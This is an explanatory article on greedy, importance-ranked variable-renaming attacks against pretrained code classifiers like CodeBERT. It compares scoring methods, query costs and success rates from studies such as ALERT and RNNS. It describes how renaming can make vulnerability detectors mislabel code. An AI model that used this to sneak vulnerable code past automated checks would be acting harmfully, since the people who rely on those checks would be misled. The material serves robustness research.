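# Greedy importance-ranked variable renaming as an attack on pretrained code models

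## What a variable-renaming attack is and how it is scored

A variable-renaming attack changes the names of variables in a program to make a machine-learning classifier label the program differently, without changing what the program does. The classifier takes source code as input and returns a label, for instance whether the code contains a security flaw or which programmer wrote it. Researchers mostly use these attacks to test how much classifiers depend on names, but someone who writes vulnerable code might also use one to get it past an automatic checker.

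Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, illustrate the idea with a C function whose body is one line long:

```
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *buffer)
{
    return buffer->offset == 0;
}
```

The classifier in their example, which they fine-tuned from the pretrained code model CodeBERT, labelled this function correctly. They then renamed the parameter `buffer` to `queue` in both places where it occurs, and the classifier mislabelled the function. The type is still `Buffer`, the function is still `buffer_empty`, and the compiled code behaves identically.

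The classifier under attack is called the *victim model*, the altered program is an *adversarial example*, and renaming a variable everywhere it occurs is *identifier substitution*. The first stage of ALERT, an attack by Yang and colleagues, scores each variable by how much the prediction changes when the attacker hides its name. This stage then renames the variables in order of score, keeping for each one the new name that most degrades the model's prediction. Several later attacks use the same greedy, importance-ranked method with different scores or sources of names.

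### The victim models

Most of the experiments target classifiers built on CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT or CodeT5. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) trained CodeBERT, a Transformer (the neural-network design behind most current language models) with 125 million parameters, on functions from public GitHub repositories, about 2.1 million with documentation and 6.4 million without. The main training exercise, masked-token prediction, hides 15% of the tokens in a function and its documentation, and the model learns to restore them from the surrounding text. A second exercise trains the model to spot tokens that a simple generator has swapped in. Neither exercise needs human labels, and masked-token prediction rewards the model for learning which names go with which code.

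The training data cover Python, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Ruby and Go. They do not include C, although one of the standard attack tasks uses only C functions.

CodeBERT's tokenizer splits rare words, including variable names, into *sub-tokens*. In an example from Yang and colleagues, `index2dict` becomes `index`, `2` and `dict`. The model can therefore accept any legal name, however odd. A long name fills more positions in the input, and Yang and colleagues warn that an extremely long one can change the output for that reason alone. The model turns each sub-token into an *embedding*, a vector of numbers, and its layers then mix each vector with the others, so the final vector for `queue` depends on the code around it. A special marker at the front of the input produces one more vector, which represents the whole program.

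To build a classifier, a developer attaches a small output layer to that whole-program vector and continues training on labelled examples, a process called fine-tuning. The output layer gives one probability per class, and the attack uses these probabilities.

In *GraphCodeBERT*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2020) added the program's data flow to the input as a graph, with a node for each variable occurrence and an arrow wherever one variable's value feeds into another. For `v = max_value - min_value`, arrows run from `max_value` and `min_value` to `v`. They reasoned that programmers do not always choose informative names, so a model should be able to work out what `v` is from where its value comes from. Renaming leaves the arrows in place but changes the variable names at the nodes, which the model also reads as tokens, so GraphCodeBERT need not withstand renaming better than CodeBERT. Yang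 and colleagues found that ALERT fooled GraphCodeBERT more often than CodeBERT on vulnerability detection (76.95% of programs against 53.62%) but less often on clone detection (7.96% against 27.79%).

CodeT5, a third victim in the later studies, builds on the T5 architecture and serves for generating code as well as for classifying it.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access holds the victim model's weights and can compute gradients, which show directly how each part of the input affects the output. Greedy renaming attacks assume only *score-based black-box access*, where the attacker submits a program and gets back only the predicted label with its probabilities. Yang and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that companies deploy models on remote servers that outsiders can only query.

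This assumption is weaker than white-box access but still generous to the attacker. Wen, Hu and colleagues note in *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*, a 2025 benchmark of such attacks, that systems like ChatGPT don't expose their probabilities and that querying them many times is expensive. ALERT also draws its candidate names from the public pretrained model that the victim is built on. Only the fine-tuned classifier is closed to the attacker, whereas someone attacking an unfamiliar service would also have to guess the underlying model.

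The attacks are also untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as a success. This matters a great deal when there are many classes, but not when there are two, since only one label is then wrong. *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack called RNNS that changed the predicted author of 73.39% of programs in a task with 66 authors. The rate fell to 6.4% when the attack had to produce a particular wrong author.

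### From synonyms to identifiers

The method comes from attacks on classifiers of English text. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which deletes each word of a text in turn and ranks the words by how much the prediction changes. It then works down the ranking until the label flips. For each word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms from a set of word embeddings built for that purpose, discards those that have the wrong part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much, and keeps the replacement that lowers the model's confidence most. On movie reviews averaging 20 words, the attack reduced the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT, the text model on which CodeBERT's design is based, from 86.0% to 11.5%, with 166 queries.

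*BERT-Attack* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) also ranked words by importance, but masked each word instead of deleting it. It used BERT's masked-token prediction to propose replacements that fit the sentence. Against a BERT classifier of longer film reviews, it reduced accuracy to 11.4% with 454 queries, compared with 13.6% and 1,134 queries for TextFooler. Yang and colleagues cite BERT-Attack as the inspiration for ranking variables by importance.

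In ordinary text, an attacker can usually replace one occurrence of a word without changing the others, but a variable in code has to be renamed everywhere it appears. A single renaming therefore alters the input in many places, and a name that has little effect at any one position can still matter if it appears many times.

The attacker also can't rely on a thesaurus for synonyms, because variable names are full of abbreviations and private jargon, and a name like `index2dict` has no entry. The attacker needs another source of names, and the choice of source is a large part of the attack's design.

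In exchange, a valid renaming preserves the program's behaviour by construction, whereas attacks on text have no such guarantee of preserving meaning. TextFooler can only estimate whether a sentence still means the same, and Li and colleagues had to filter out antonyms in sentiment tasks because a masked language model does not distinguish "good" from "bad". Renaming `lowest` to `highest` would mislead a human reader, but the program would run as before. Some researchers also require the new name to resemble the old one, but an attacker who only needs to preserve behaviour can ignore this requirement.

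The guarantee holds only if the attack follows the programming language's rules. *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested a word-substitution attack made for English on 1,000 C and C++ programs that an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, had classified correctly. The LSTM misclassified 92.5% of the altered programs, but only 11.1% of those were still valid code, so the real success rate was 10.3%. The paper's own renaming attack caused the same classifier to misclassify 71.3% of programs, and all the altered programs were valid.

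The Metropolis–Hastings Modifier (MHM) is a renaming attack that later papers use as the standard baseline. It picks a variable and a new name at random. It always accepts the renaming if the probability of the correct label falls, and otherwise accepts it with a probability that shrinks the more the correct label's probability rises. Because MHM does not rank variables, comparing a ranked attack with it gives a first indication of how much guided search helps.

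### Which renamings count as valid

Yang and colleagues use a parser to extract the variable names and then apply these rules:

- Only local variables are eligible, meaning those that the snippet itself defines. Function parameters count, as the `buffer` example shows.
- The new name replaces the old one at every occurrence.
- The new name obeys the language's spelling rules for identifiers and is not a reserved keyword such as `while`.
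- The new name does not already occur in the code.
- A variable that shares its name with a field of a data structure stays as it is, presumably because a replacement by name could alter the field too.

Wen and colleagues use the example of a Java program that reads a list of numbers, works out how many times 2 divides each of them, and prints the smallest result. The variable `count` occurs four times. Renaming all four occurrences to `nil` is valid because Java does not reserve that word, and it changes the model's guess about which contest problem the program solves from "Shift only" to "*3 or /2". Java would reject the program if only three were renamed, because the program would then refer to an undeclared variable. It would also reject `temp` as the new name, because the program already uses that name and would declare it twice.

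The rules vary a little between papers. The original MHM, for instance, also renames functions that the snippet defines. Zhang and colleagues compiled and ran the programs MHM produced, and found that all gave the same output as the originals on the test cases.

### The usual tasks

Four classification tasks recur in this literature. The sizes and clean accuracies below (accuracy on unaltered test programs) are those of Wen and colleagues.

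| Task and dataset | Language | Classes | Train / validation / test | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection (Devign) | C | 2 | 21,854 / 2,732 / 2,732 | 63.98% | 62.45% | 62.74% |
| Clone detection (BigCloneBench) | Java | 2 | 90,102 / 4,000 / 4,000 | 93.68% | 96.28% | 95.55% |
| Authorship attribution (Google Code Jam) | Python | 66 | 528 / none / 132 | 82.58% | 75.00% | 78.03% |
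| Problem classification (Java250) | Java | 250 | 62,500 / none / 12,500 | 95.25% | 97.07% | 92.07% |

Devign consists of functions from two open-source C projects, FFmpeg and QEMU, and the model decides whether a function is vulnerable. The low accuracy on Devign makes a successful attack harder to interpret. In clone detection, the model decides whether two Java methods do the same thing. The dataset, BigCloneBench, contains more than six million true pairs and 260,000 false ones, so Yang and colleagues drew a balanced sample of manageable size. In authorship attribution, the model identifies who wrote an entry to Google's programming contest. The original collection had ten files from each of 70 authors, and 660 files remained after Yang and colleagues removed the C++ files. Java250 contains solutions to 250 problems from two online judging sites, and the model identifies which problem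 a solution solves.

Experiments on datasets with the same name can differ. For Java250, the RNNS paper by Zhang and colleagues uses 48,000 training, 11,909 validation and 15,000 test programs. For authorship attribution with CodeBERT, it reports a clean accuracy of 82.57%, in line with Wen and colleagues, while Yang and colleagues report 90.35% on a split of the same size.

Authorship results deserve particular caution because an accuracy of 82.58% on 132 test files leaves only 109 programs to attack. Each program changes the success rate by almost a full percentage point, and the sampling error for a success rate near 35% is about nine points either way. Comparisons between two attacks on the same 109 programs are somewhat more precise, but a gap of two or three points still represents only two or three programs.

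### Success rate, change rate and query count

Yang and colleagues define the attack success rate over a set X of programs that the victim model M classifies correctly and that contain at least one local variable:

ASR = |{x ∈ X : M(x′) ≠ M(x)}| / |X|

Here x′ is the program that the attack produces from x. X contains only correctly classified programs, so the model's ordinary mistakes don't count as successes for the attack. Papers on text attacks more often report the accuracy that remains after the attack, which is roughly the clean accuracy times (1 − ASR). ALERT's ASR of 53.62% against CodeBERT on Devign, where the clean accuracy is 63.76%, means that the model still classifies about 30% of the test functions correctly under attack. The same calculation gives about 70% for clone detection.

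Success rates seem to reproduce reasonably well. Zhang and colleagues reran ALERT from its published code when they tested RNNS. Their rates for ALERT are within three percentage points of those Yang and colleagues reported on the six combinations of task and model that both teams cover.

The variable change rate measures how much of the program the attack had to touch:

VCR = Σᵢ nᵢ / Σᵢ mᵢ

The i-th program has mᵢ local variables, and the attack renames nᵢ of them. The formula divides the total number of renamed variables across all programs by the total number of local variables, so programs with many variables affect the result most. A lower value is better for the attacker because fewer edits are harder to notice. Zhang and colleagues instead report the average number of variables renamed per successful attack and the change in name length.

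The query count is the number of times the attack runs the victim model. Writing q(x) for the queries spent on program x, the average over a set S of programs is

Q = (1/|S|) · Σ q(x), summed over x in S

and the papers do not agree on S. In the RNNS paper, Zhang and colleagues average over input programs whether or not the attack succeeds. Wen and colleagues count only the queries behind successful adversarial examples. The choice matters because a successful attack stops early, while a failed one works through every variable first. Suppose an attack succeeds on four programs out of ten, with 100 queries for each success and 600 for each failure. The average over successes is 100, and the average over all ten programs is 400.

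The published counts differ by far more than this. For CodeBERT on vulnerability detection, Zhang and colleagues measured 1,080 queries per program for ALERT, which runs a greedy search and then a genetic algorithm if the greedy search fails. Wen and colleagues report 17,796 for greedy search alone. They averaged over successes only, which should have made their figure smaller, so the two teams must also differ in what they count as a query or in how they add the queries up. Query counts can rank the attacks within one paper, but the absolute numbers mean very little across papers.

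## How the greedy search works and what it costs in queries

The query count of a greedy attack depends mostly on how many variables the program has, how many names the attack may try for each, and how soon it reaches a renaming that works. The algorithm itself is short. ALERT's first stage, which Yang and colleagues call Greedy-Attack, amounts to this:

```
rank the variables of program c, most important first
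current = c
for each variable v in that order:
    for each candidate name s for v:
        trial = current, with v renamed to s everywhere
        if the model's label for trial differs from its label for c:
            return trial                     # success
    current = the trial with the lowest true-label probability
return current                               # failure
```

ALERT extracts the variables and builds their candidate lists before the greedy search starts. Building the lists doesn't add to the query count, because the attacker can run the public pretrained model privately.

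The first line needs an importance score for every variable. To compute it, ALERT hides each occurrence of the variable in turn and adds up the drops in the true label's probability, which takes one query per occurrence. It scores and ranks the variables once, on the original program, and keeps that order throughout (a *fixed ranking*).

The attack goes through the variables one at a time and tries each candidate name for the current variable. It stops and returns the altered program as soon as the predicted label changes. If no candidate changes the label, the attack keeps the renaming that gave the true label the lowest probability and moves on to the next variable. Later trials start from this altered program, so several renamings that each have little effect can together change the label. The search is greedy because it never reconsiders a name it has chosen.

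Yang and colleagues' pseudocode has a small gap because it keeps the best candidate without comparing it with the current name. If every candidate raised the true label's probability, the attack would still adopt the one that raised it least. An implementation can keep the old name in such cases without extra queries, because it has already obtained the true label's probability for the current program.

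### A run on a short program

Suppose a vulnerability classifier correctly labels this C function "not vulnerable", with a probability of 0.80:

```
int checksum(unsigned char *data, int len)
{
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < len; i++)
        total += data[i];
    return total;
}
```

The function's four local variables occur 11 times: `i` four times, `total` three times, and `data` and `len` twice each. Each variable has only three candidate names to keep the run short. All the probabilities are made up. After 11 masking queries, the variables rank by importance score in the order `data`, `total`, `len`, `i`.

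| Variable | Names tried, with the resulting probability of "not vulnerable" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `data` | `buffer` 0.71, `bytes` 0.66, `input` 0.74 | The attack keeps `bytes` |
| `total` | `sum` 0.58, `count` 0.61, `result` 0.63 | The attack keeps `sum` |
| `len` | `size` 0.52, `n` 0.47 | The label flips and the attack stops |

With two classes, the label flips when the probability of the true class falls below 0.5. The attack never tries the third name for `len`, and `i` keeps its name. The flip also depends on the earlier renamings. In the original function, changing `len` to `n` might have lowered the probability only from 0.80 to 0.70.

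The run takes 20 queries: 1 for the original program, 11 for the ranking and 8 for candidate names. The ranking did not save queries here, because the four lists hold only 12 names in total, and an attack that took the variables in arbitrary order would have used at most 13 queries. If each list held 30 names, there would be 120 to get through, and 11 queries for a good order would be few by comparison.

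### Counting the queries

Write R for the number of ranking queries and k₁, k₂, … for the lengths of the candidate lists, in the order in which the attack takes the variables. If the label flips on the p-th name for the f-th variable, the attack costs

Q(success) = 1 + R + k₁ + … + k_(f−1) + p

If it goes through all V variables without a flip, it costs

Q(failure) = 1 + R + k₁ + … + k_V

A good order makes f small, so that the attack works through fewer useless lists before the one that matters. On a failure there is nothing to save, because the attack tries every name for every variable and the sum is the same in any order. Ranking can therefore save queries only on attacks that succeed, and it adds R queries to the cost of every attack. (Order can also affect whether a greedy attack succeeds, since it determines which names accumulate. The calculations below ignore this.)

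Candidate lists usually contain about 30 names. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, a 2023 comparison of four earlier attacks, follows them in using 30 candidates per identifier. Wen and colleagues kept 30 names per variable when they judged candidates by similarity to the old name, and 90 when they compared embeddings of the whole program. ALERT applies the limit of 30 to each occurrence of a variable, then merges the lists and removes duplicates and illegal names, so a variable that occurs four times could have as many as 120 candidates.

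Zhang and colleagues observe in the RNNS paper that ALERT keeps its lists of candidate names short because it tries the names one by one. A failed search uses fewer queries when the list is short, but a short list may leave out the one name that would have worked.

Even with long candidate lists, greedy search tests only a tiny fraction of the possible renamings. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of search algorithms for attacks on text, gives the number of altered inputs as (T + 1)^W − 1 for W words with T replacements each. By the same formula, a program with 5 variables and 30 candidates for each has about 28.6 million altered versions, ignoring clashes between the new names, and greedy search tests at most 150 of them.

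ALERT's description is ambiguous about the query count. In the pseudocode, the attack stops at the first name that flips the label, as above. In the text, it sends all the variants for a variable to the victim model and then checks whether any of them flipped the label. Under that reading, the attack queries every name in the last list instead of only the first p. The worked run would take 21 queries instead of 20, and with lists of 30 names the difference could be as large as 29.

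### When ranking pays for itself

In this example, a program has 5 variables with 30 candidate names each, and 12 variable occurrences that the attack masks one at a time. Whenever an attack succeeds, the 15th candidate for a single variable flips the label, and renaming the other variables has no effect. The figures below exclude the first query, on the original program, because every method makes it.

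A perfect ranking puts the decisive variable first, so a successful attack takes 27 queries, 12 for the ranking and 15 for the search. With random order, the decisive variable is equally likely to come anywhere from first to fifth, so a success takes 15, 45, 75, 105 or 135 queries, an average of 75. A failed attack takes 150 queries in random order and 162 with ranking.

| | Successful attack | Failed attack |
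|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking | 27 | 162 |
| Random order, on average | 75 | 150 |

Ranking thus saves 48 queries on each success and wastes 12 on each failure. If a share s of attacks succeeds, the average saving per program is

48s − 12(1 − s) = 60s − 12

which is positive only when s is above 20%.

Measured success rates fall on both sides of that threshold. Using Greedy-Attack alone, Yang and colleagues flipped CodeBERT's predictions for 49.42% of programs in vulnerability detection, 30.28% in authorship attribution and 23.20% in clone detection. Against GraphCodeBERT, the rate for clone detection was only 6.75%. With the illustration's other numbers unchanged, ranking would save about 18 queries per program (16%) at the highest of these four rates and add about 8 at the lowest.

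Averaged over successful attacks alone, the number of queries would fall from 75 to 27, or 64%, in both cases. On that measure, Wen and colleagues found that masking-based ranking saved only 14% and 17% in a slightly wider search, which suggests that real rankings and programs are not close to this ideal case.

### What moves the break-even point

Suppose all lists have the same length K, and let d be the number of useless lists that ranking spares the attack, on average, when it succeeds. Ranking then saves queries overall if

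s > R / (d × K)

In the illustration, the attack goes through two useless lists on average with random order and none with a perfect ranking, so d is 2 and the threshold is 12 / (2 × 30) = 20%. The position of the successful name within its list doesn't affect the threshold, because the attack has to reach that name under either order. For the same reason, sending whole lists at once doesn't change the threshold.

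The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the illustration | Ranking queries (R) | Candidate queries spared per success (d × K) | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 60 | 20% |
| Ranking puts one useless variable first, on average | 12 | 30 | 40% |
| 24 occurrences instead of 12 | 24 | 60 | 40% |
| 10 candidates per variable | 12 | 20 | 60% |
| 90 candidates per variable | 12 | 180 | 7% |
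| Either of two variables can flip the label | 12 | 30 | 40% |
| Ranking tests 16 names per variable | 80 | 60 | Never |

An imperfect ranking takes as many queries as a perfect one but lets the search skip fewer lists. If it placed two useless variables ahead of the decisive one on average, it would be no better than random order, and the 12 queries used for ranking would be wasted. The errors also compound, so with one useless variable in front and 24 occurrences to mask, the break-even point rises to 80%.

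More occurrences require more masking queries, but in ALERT they can also lengthen the candidate lists, since each occurrence contributes up to 30 names. If those names never overlapped, 12 occurrences would yield 360 candidates, or 72 per variable if spread evenly, and the threshold would fall to about 8%. Some overlap is likely because the model generates names for the same variable at each of its occurrences, so the threshold for such a program is probably between 8% and 20%.

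Ranking helps less when several variables can each flip the label, because random order then finds one of them sooner. If the flip instead requires two particular renamings together, random order goes through three full lists on average before it reaches the second of the pair, and a perfect ranking goes through one. The difference is still two lists, so the threshold stays at 20%.

The last row of the table uses the ranking method of RNNS, in which Zhang and colleagues replace each variable with 16 fixed names of one to five characters. Ranking 5 variables this way takes 80 queries, which is more than a perfect order could save with lists of 30. With lists of 90, the same ranking would break even at 44%. The comparison is slightly unfair to RNNS because a fixed name can be a valid renaming, so a ranking query that flips the label could end the attack. Masking a variable, by contrast, doesn't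 produce a usable program.

Ranking helps least in programs with few variables. In the `buffer_empty` example, `buffer` is the only local variable, so there is nothing to rank, and an attack that still masks both its occurrences wastes two queries.

Yang and colleagues also favor ranking because an early success leaves more of the program's original names in place. In the illustration, the attack renames one variable with a perfect ranking and an average of three in random order, assuming it adopts a new name for each variable it tries. An attacker who wants the altered code to look normal may find it worth 12 queries to rename fewer variables, even when few attacks succeed.

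### Query limits and the evidence from text

The calculation changes again if the attacker has a query limit. Suppose it is 50 per program, again excluding the shared first query. A perfect ranking finds the decisive name in 27 queries. Random order finds it in time only if the variable comes first or second, which happens in two cases out of five. Failed attacks stop at 50 queries under either method, so ranking no longer makes them use more queries. With a limit of 20, however, the ranked attack runs out of queries after trying eight names, while random order still succeeds one time in five.

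Yoo and colleagues found much the same pattern in text. They attacked BERT on three English datasets and an LSTM on two of them, using three sources of synonyms, and varied the search while keeping the replacements constant. Ranking words by masking or deletion produced more successes than random order except at the smallest query limits. They attributed that exception to the queries used for ranking, since both methods query the model once for every word before trying any replacement.

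Without a query limit, random order used fewer queries per successful attack than either ranking method in all 15 combinations of model, dataset and synonym source. In attacks on BERT that used long Yelp reviews and synonyms from word embeddings, deletion-based ranking used 189 queries per success and random order used 61. However, random order succeeded on only 29.9% of reviews, compared with 33.7% for deletion-based ranking. This difference may explain part of random order's apparent efficiency, because the reviews it fails on are probably harder and the average covers only successes.

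Their clearest evidence against ranking comes from SNLI, a dataset of short sentence pairs. With the same synonym source and victim, a search with deletion-based ranking used 22 queries per success, while a greedy search that skipped ranking and tested every replacement for every word in each round used 7. A whole sentence must therefore have had about seven or fewer valid replacements on average, so ranking the words took more queries than trying every replacement, as in the `checksum` run. Code usually has more candidates per ranking query. The 5-variable illustration has 150 candidate names for 12 ranking queries.

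The unranked greedy search needs many queries on longer inputs, because it tests every remaining option again after each change. Yoo and colleagues report that it takes on the order of W² × T queries, compared with W × T for ranked greedy search. With 5 variables and 30 candidates each, a failed attack would take 30 × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 450 queries, against 162 with ranking. In return, the attacker can make a better-informed choice at each step. On the Yelp reviews, with synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet, the unranked search made BERT misclassify 63.2% of texts with 1,480 queries per success, compared with 54.3% and 238 queries for deletion-based ranking.

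Some recent work on code accepts the higher number of queries. The renaming stage in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) tests every candidate name for every identifier it has not yet settled, picks the best, and repeats. It also allows a limited number of moves that bring no improvement. Greedy-Attack cannot compare such moves with one another because it passes through the variables only once.

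## Scoring which variable matters most

An importance score has to indicate, before the search starts, which variables have a damaging name on their candidate lists. Trying every name would settle the matter, but the point of ranking is to avoid most of those queries. Attackers therefore usually measure something cheaper that they expect to go along with the damage. The scores in use measure one or more of these quantities:

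- reliance on the present name: how far the true label's probability falls when the attacker hides the name
- sensitivity to other names: how much the model's probabilities vary as different names take its place
- available damage: how far the best name on the candidate list lowers the true label's probability

How much hiding a variable's name lowers the model's confidence can differ from how much renaming the variable lowers it. Suppose a classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.90, partly because one variable is named `buffer`. Hiding that name lowers the probability to 0.70, but the candidate replacements, `buf`, `data` and `bytes`, give the model much the same information, and the best of them lowers it only to 0.86. Another variable is named `x`. Hiding that name changes nothing because it gives the model no information, but renaming the variable to `secret` lowers the probability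 to 0.60. A score based on hiding names ranks `buffer` first, so the attack tries all of its candidates before it reaches `x`, where renaming can do more damage.

### Hiding one word at a time

Write P(x) for the true label's probability on input x. TextFooler, the attack on English text, deletes a word w and computes

I(w) = P(x) − P(x without w)

If the deletion changes the predicted label, Jin and colleagues add the rise in the new label's probability, which they write as a second case of the formula:

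I(w) = [P(x) − P(x without w)] + [P_new(x without w) − P_new(x)]

With two classes, if deleting a word flips the label, the new label's probability rises by exactly as much as the true label's falls, so the extra term doubles the word's score. The doubling never changes the words' ranking, because a word whose deletion flips the label already causes a larger drop in the true label's probability than any word whose deletion doesn't.

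With more than two classes, a word can rank higher even if deleting it lowers the true label's probability less. Suppose the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the first is correct. Deleting one word changes these to 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, so the word scores 0.10, the true label's loss. Deleting another changes them to 0.42, 0.45 and 0.13, so the model now predicts the second class. The true label loses only 0.08, but the score also includes the new label's gain of 0.15, so this word scores 0.23 and ranks first.

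BERT-Attack keeps the word's place in the sentence and puts a mask there:

I(w) = o(x) − o(x with w masked)

Here o is the true label's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. An attacker who sees only probabilities can't compute the importance score exactly, because if masking a word lowered every class's logit by 1, the importance score would be 1 but the probabilities would stay the same. Li and colleagues also attack only a set percentage of the top-ranked words, whereas ALERT continues through the whole ranking if necessary.

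Both scores take one query per word and measure reliance on the present wording. Neither tests a replacement.

### Adding up a variable's occurrences

ALERT adapts masking to variables. It replaces the i-th token of program c, which must be an occurrence of a variable, with the tokenizer's marker for an unknown token, and records the drop:

IS(i) = P(c) − P(c with occurrence i hidden)

The variable's *overall importance score* is the sum over all its occurrences:

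OIS(v) = Σ IS(i), summed over the occurrences i of v

Yang and colleagues use a sum to give more weight to variables that appear often, and they compare the score to the gradient in a white-box attack.

Summing the effects of changing each position alone should work for very small changes to an input, where that sum equals the effect of changing the positions together. But hiding a name is not a small change, and a variable's occurrences all carry the same name, so if the attacker hides one, the model can still read the name at the others.

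A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort the ranking. The model initially gives the true label a probability of 0.90. Variable A occurs twice, and hiding either occurrence lowers the probability to 0.88, but hiding both lowers it to 0.45. Variable B occurs six times. Hiding any one occurrence lowers the probability by 0.01, and hiding all six lowers it to 0.84.

| Variable | Occurrences | Drop for one hidden occurrence | ALERT's sum | Drop with all occurrences hidden |
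|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| B | 6 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The sum ranks B above A, which is the wrong order for a renaming attack because renaming a variable changes every occurrence at once. With two classes, hiding every occurrence of A is enough to flip the label. If each variable has 30 candidate names, the attack may use 30 queries on B before it tries any name for A.

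Measuring the drops in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), instead of probabilities still gives the wrong order. The summed drops are 0.41 for A and 0.64 for B, while hiding all occurrences of each variable together gives 2.40 for A and 0.54 for B. The sum is close for B because its occurrences contribute almost independently, but it is far too low for A because either occurrence can substitute for the other when only one is hidden.

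The sum can also overestimate a variable's importance. If a single odd token anywhere disturbs the model, replacing any one of a variable's 12 occurrences might lower the true label's probability by 0.10, while replacing all 12 together lowers it by only 0.15. The variable's score would be 1.20, which is more than the true label's entire original probability.

Hiding all of a variable's occurrences in one query avoids both errors and takes 2 queries instead of 8 for A and B. WIR-Random, an attack that *Generalization-Enhanced Code Vulnerability Detection via Multi-Task Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) attributes to Zeng and colleagues, scores variables in much the same way. It renames an identifier to a placeholder for "unknown", records the change in the model's probabilities, and later draws the actual replacement names at random.

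The sum doesn't seem to add anything that justifies the extra queries. It shows which positions matter, but a renaming attack can't use this because it has to change the name at every position.

### Models that produce code or text

A model that translates, repairs or summarises code has no single label whose probability could fall. Jha and Reddy (2023), in *CodeAttack*, handle this by adding up the logits along the output:

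I(w) = Σ o(t) for t = 1 … n, minus Σ o′(t) for t = 1 … q

The first sum covers the n output tokens for the original program, and the second covers the q output tokens after masking input token w. Because n and q can differ, output length affects the score. Suppose the original output has 10 tokens with an average logit of 8, and the output after masking has 12 tokens with an average of 7. The sums are 80 and 84, so the score is −4, although the model's confidence per token has dropped. Averaging instead of adding would remove this effect.

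CodeAttack scores every input token, including keywords and operators. The `checksum` function from the previous section has 11 variable occurrences but 42 tokens, counting each name, keyword and symbol as one. CodeAttack then edits individual tokens instead of renaming a variable throughout, as ALERT does, so scoring each position separately suits it better than it would suit ALERT. An attacker who wanted to rename variables could keep the scoring formula and mask all of a variable's occurrences together.

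### Trying other names instead of hiding the old one

RNNS measures sensitivity to other names. It puts each of its 16 short *probe names* in turn in place of variable v and records the probability of every class. The score, which Zhang and colleagues call uncertainty, is the variance of those probabilities, averaged over the C classes:

U(v) = (1/C) · Σ Var(pᵢ), summed over the classes i = 1 … C

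Here pᵢ is the set of 16 probabilities that class i receives, one for each probe. The attack starts with the variable that has the largest value.

Each probe replaces every occurrence of the variable at once, so the number of probes needed doesn't depend on how often the variable occurs, and the score avoids the error in the A/B example. Zhang and colleagues note that more probes, and more varied ones, would bring the estimate closer to the true value. They also warn against probes that change the length of the name too much, because these alter the program so much that the probabilities all converge on one point. The variance would then be low even for a very important variable.

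One weakness of variance is that it doesn't distinguish drops in the true label's probability from rises. Suppose a two-class model initially assigns a program's true label a probability of 0.90. For one variable, all 16 probes lower the probability to 0.60, so the variance is zero. For a second variable, eight probes leave it at 0.90 and eight raise it to 0.98, so the variance is 0.0016. The second variable ranks first, although none of its probes lowered the probability. Real probabilities won't be this tidy, but a variable whose current name the model relies on could look much like the first case.

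An attacker could instead use the same 16 queries to rank variables by the average or largest drop the probes cause in the true label's probability, which would put the first variable ahead. This score would predict the outcome of the search to the extent that the real candidates resemble the probes.

However, the average over classes captures shifts among the other labels that the true label's probability misses. In authorship attribution, the true author might have a probability of 0.40 while none of the other 65 has more than 0.10. A renaming that moves 0.45 from the other authors onto a single rival flips the label without lowering the true author's probability. ALERT's score would miss this shift because it measures only the drop in the true label's probability, but the variance would reflect it.

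### Including the candidates in the score

The most direct approach is to try the candidate names before deciding on an order. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, do this for English text, in an attack called PWWS after the paper's title. For each word wᵢ, they compute its *saliency*, the drop when an unknown word replaces it:

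S(i) = P(x) − P(x with wᵢ unknown)

They then try every synonym of the word in the original text and keep the one that lowers the true label's probability most. Call that drop G(i). The words go in descending order of

H(i) = softmax(S)(i) · G(i)

where the softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1:

softmax(S)(i) = exp(S(i)) / Σ exp(S(k)), summed over all words k

The score combines the model's reliance on the current name with the damage a rename can do, but the damage counts for far more. Two saliencies for the same text can differ by at most 1, because each is the same starting probability minus another probability. One weight can therefore be at most e ≈ 2.72 times another, and the two are usually nearly equal. In the earlier example, `buffer` has a saliency of 0.20 and `x` has 0, so the weight for `buffer` is only 1.22 times as large. The best gain is 0.04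 for `buffer` and 0.30 for `x`, so PWWS would put `x` first by a wide margin.

The order is good because the attacker has already tested every candidate name before ranking the variables. When all occurrences of a variable are changed together, the ranking takes one query per variable for the saliencies and one for each of its candidate names. The table gives the number of queries each score needs for the example from the previous section, which has 5 variables, 12 occurrences and 30 candidates per variable. As before, the counts exclude the query on the original program.

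| Score | What it measures | Ranking queries | In the illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding one occurrence at a time and adding the drops (ALERT) | Reliance on the present name | One per occurrence | 12 |
| Hiding all occurrences together | Reliance on the present name | One per variable | 5 |
| Variance over 16 probe names (RNNS) | Sensitivity to other names | 16 per variable | 80 |
| Saliency times best gain (PWWS, adapted to variables) | Reliance and available damage | One per variable and one per candidate | 155 |

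PWWS needs very few queries after the ranking, because it has already chosen a replacement for each word and only has to insert them in order. In the illustration, where one variable can flip the label by itself, a successful attack would take 156 queries, compared with 27 if ALERT's method ranked the variables perfectly. Stopping as soon as a tested name flips the label would reduce the 156 to about 80 on average, 5 more than taking the variables in random order. Failed attacks take about the same number of queries with either method (160 and 162), since both try every name once.

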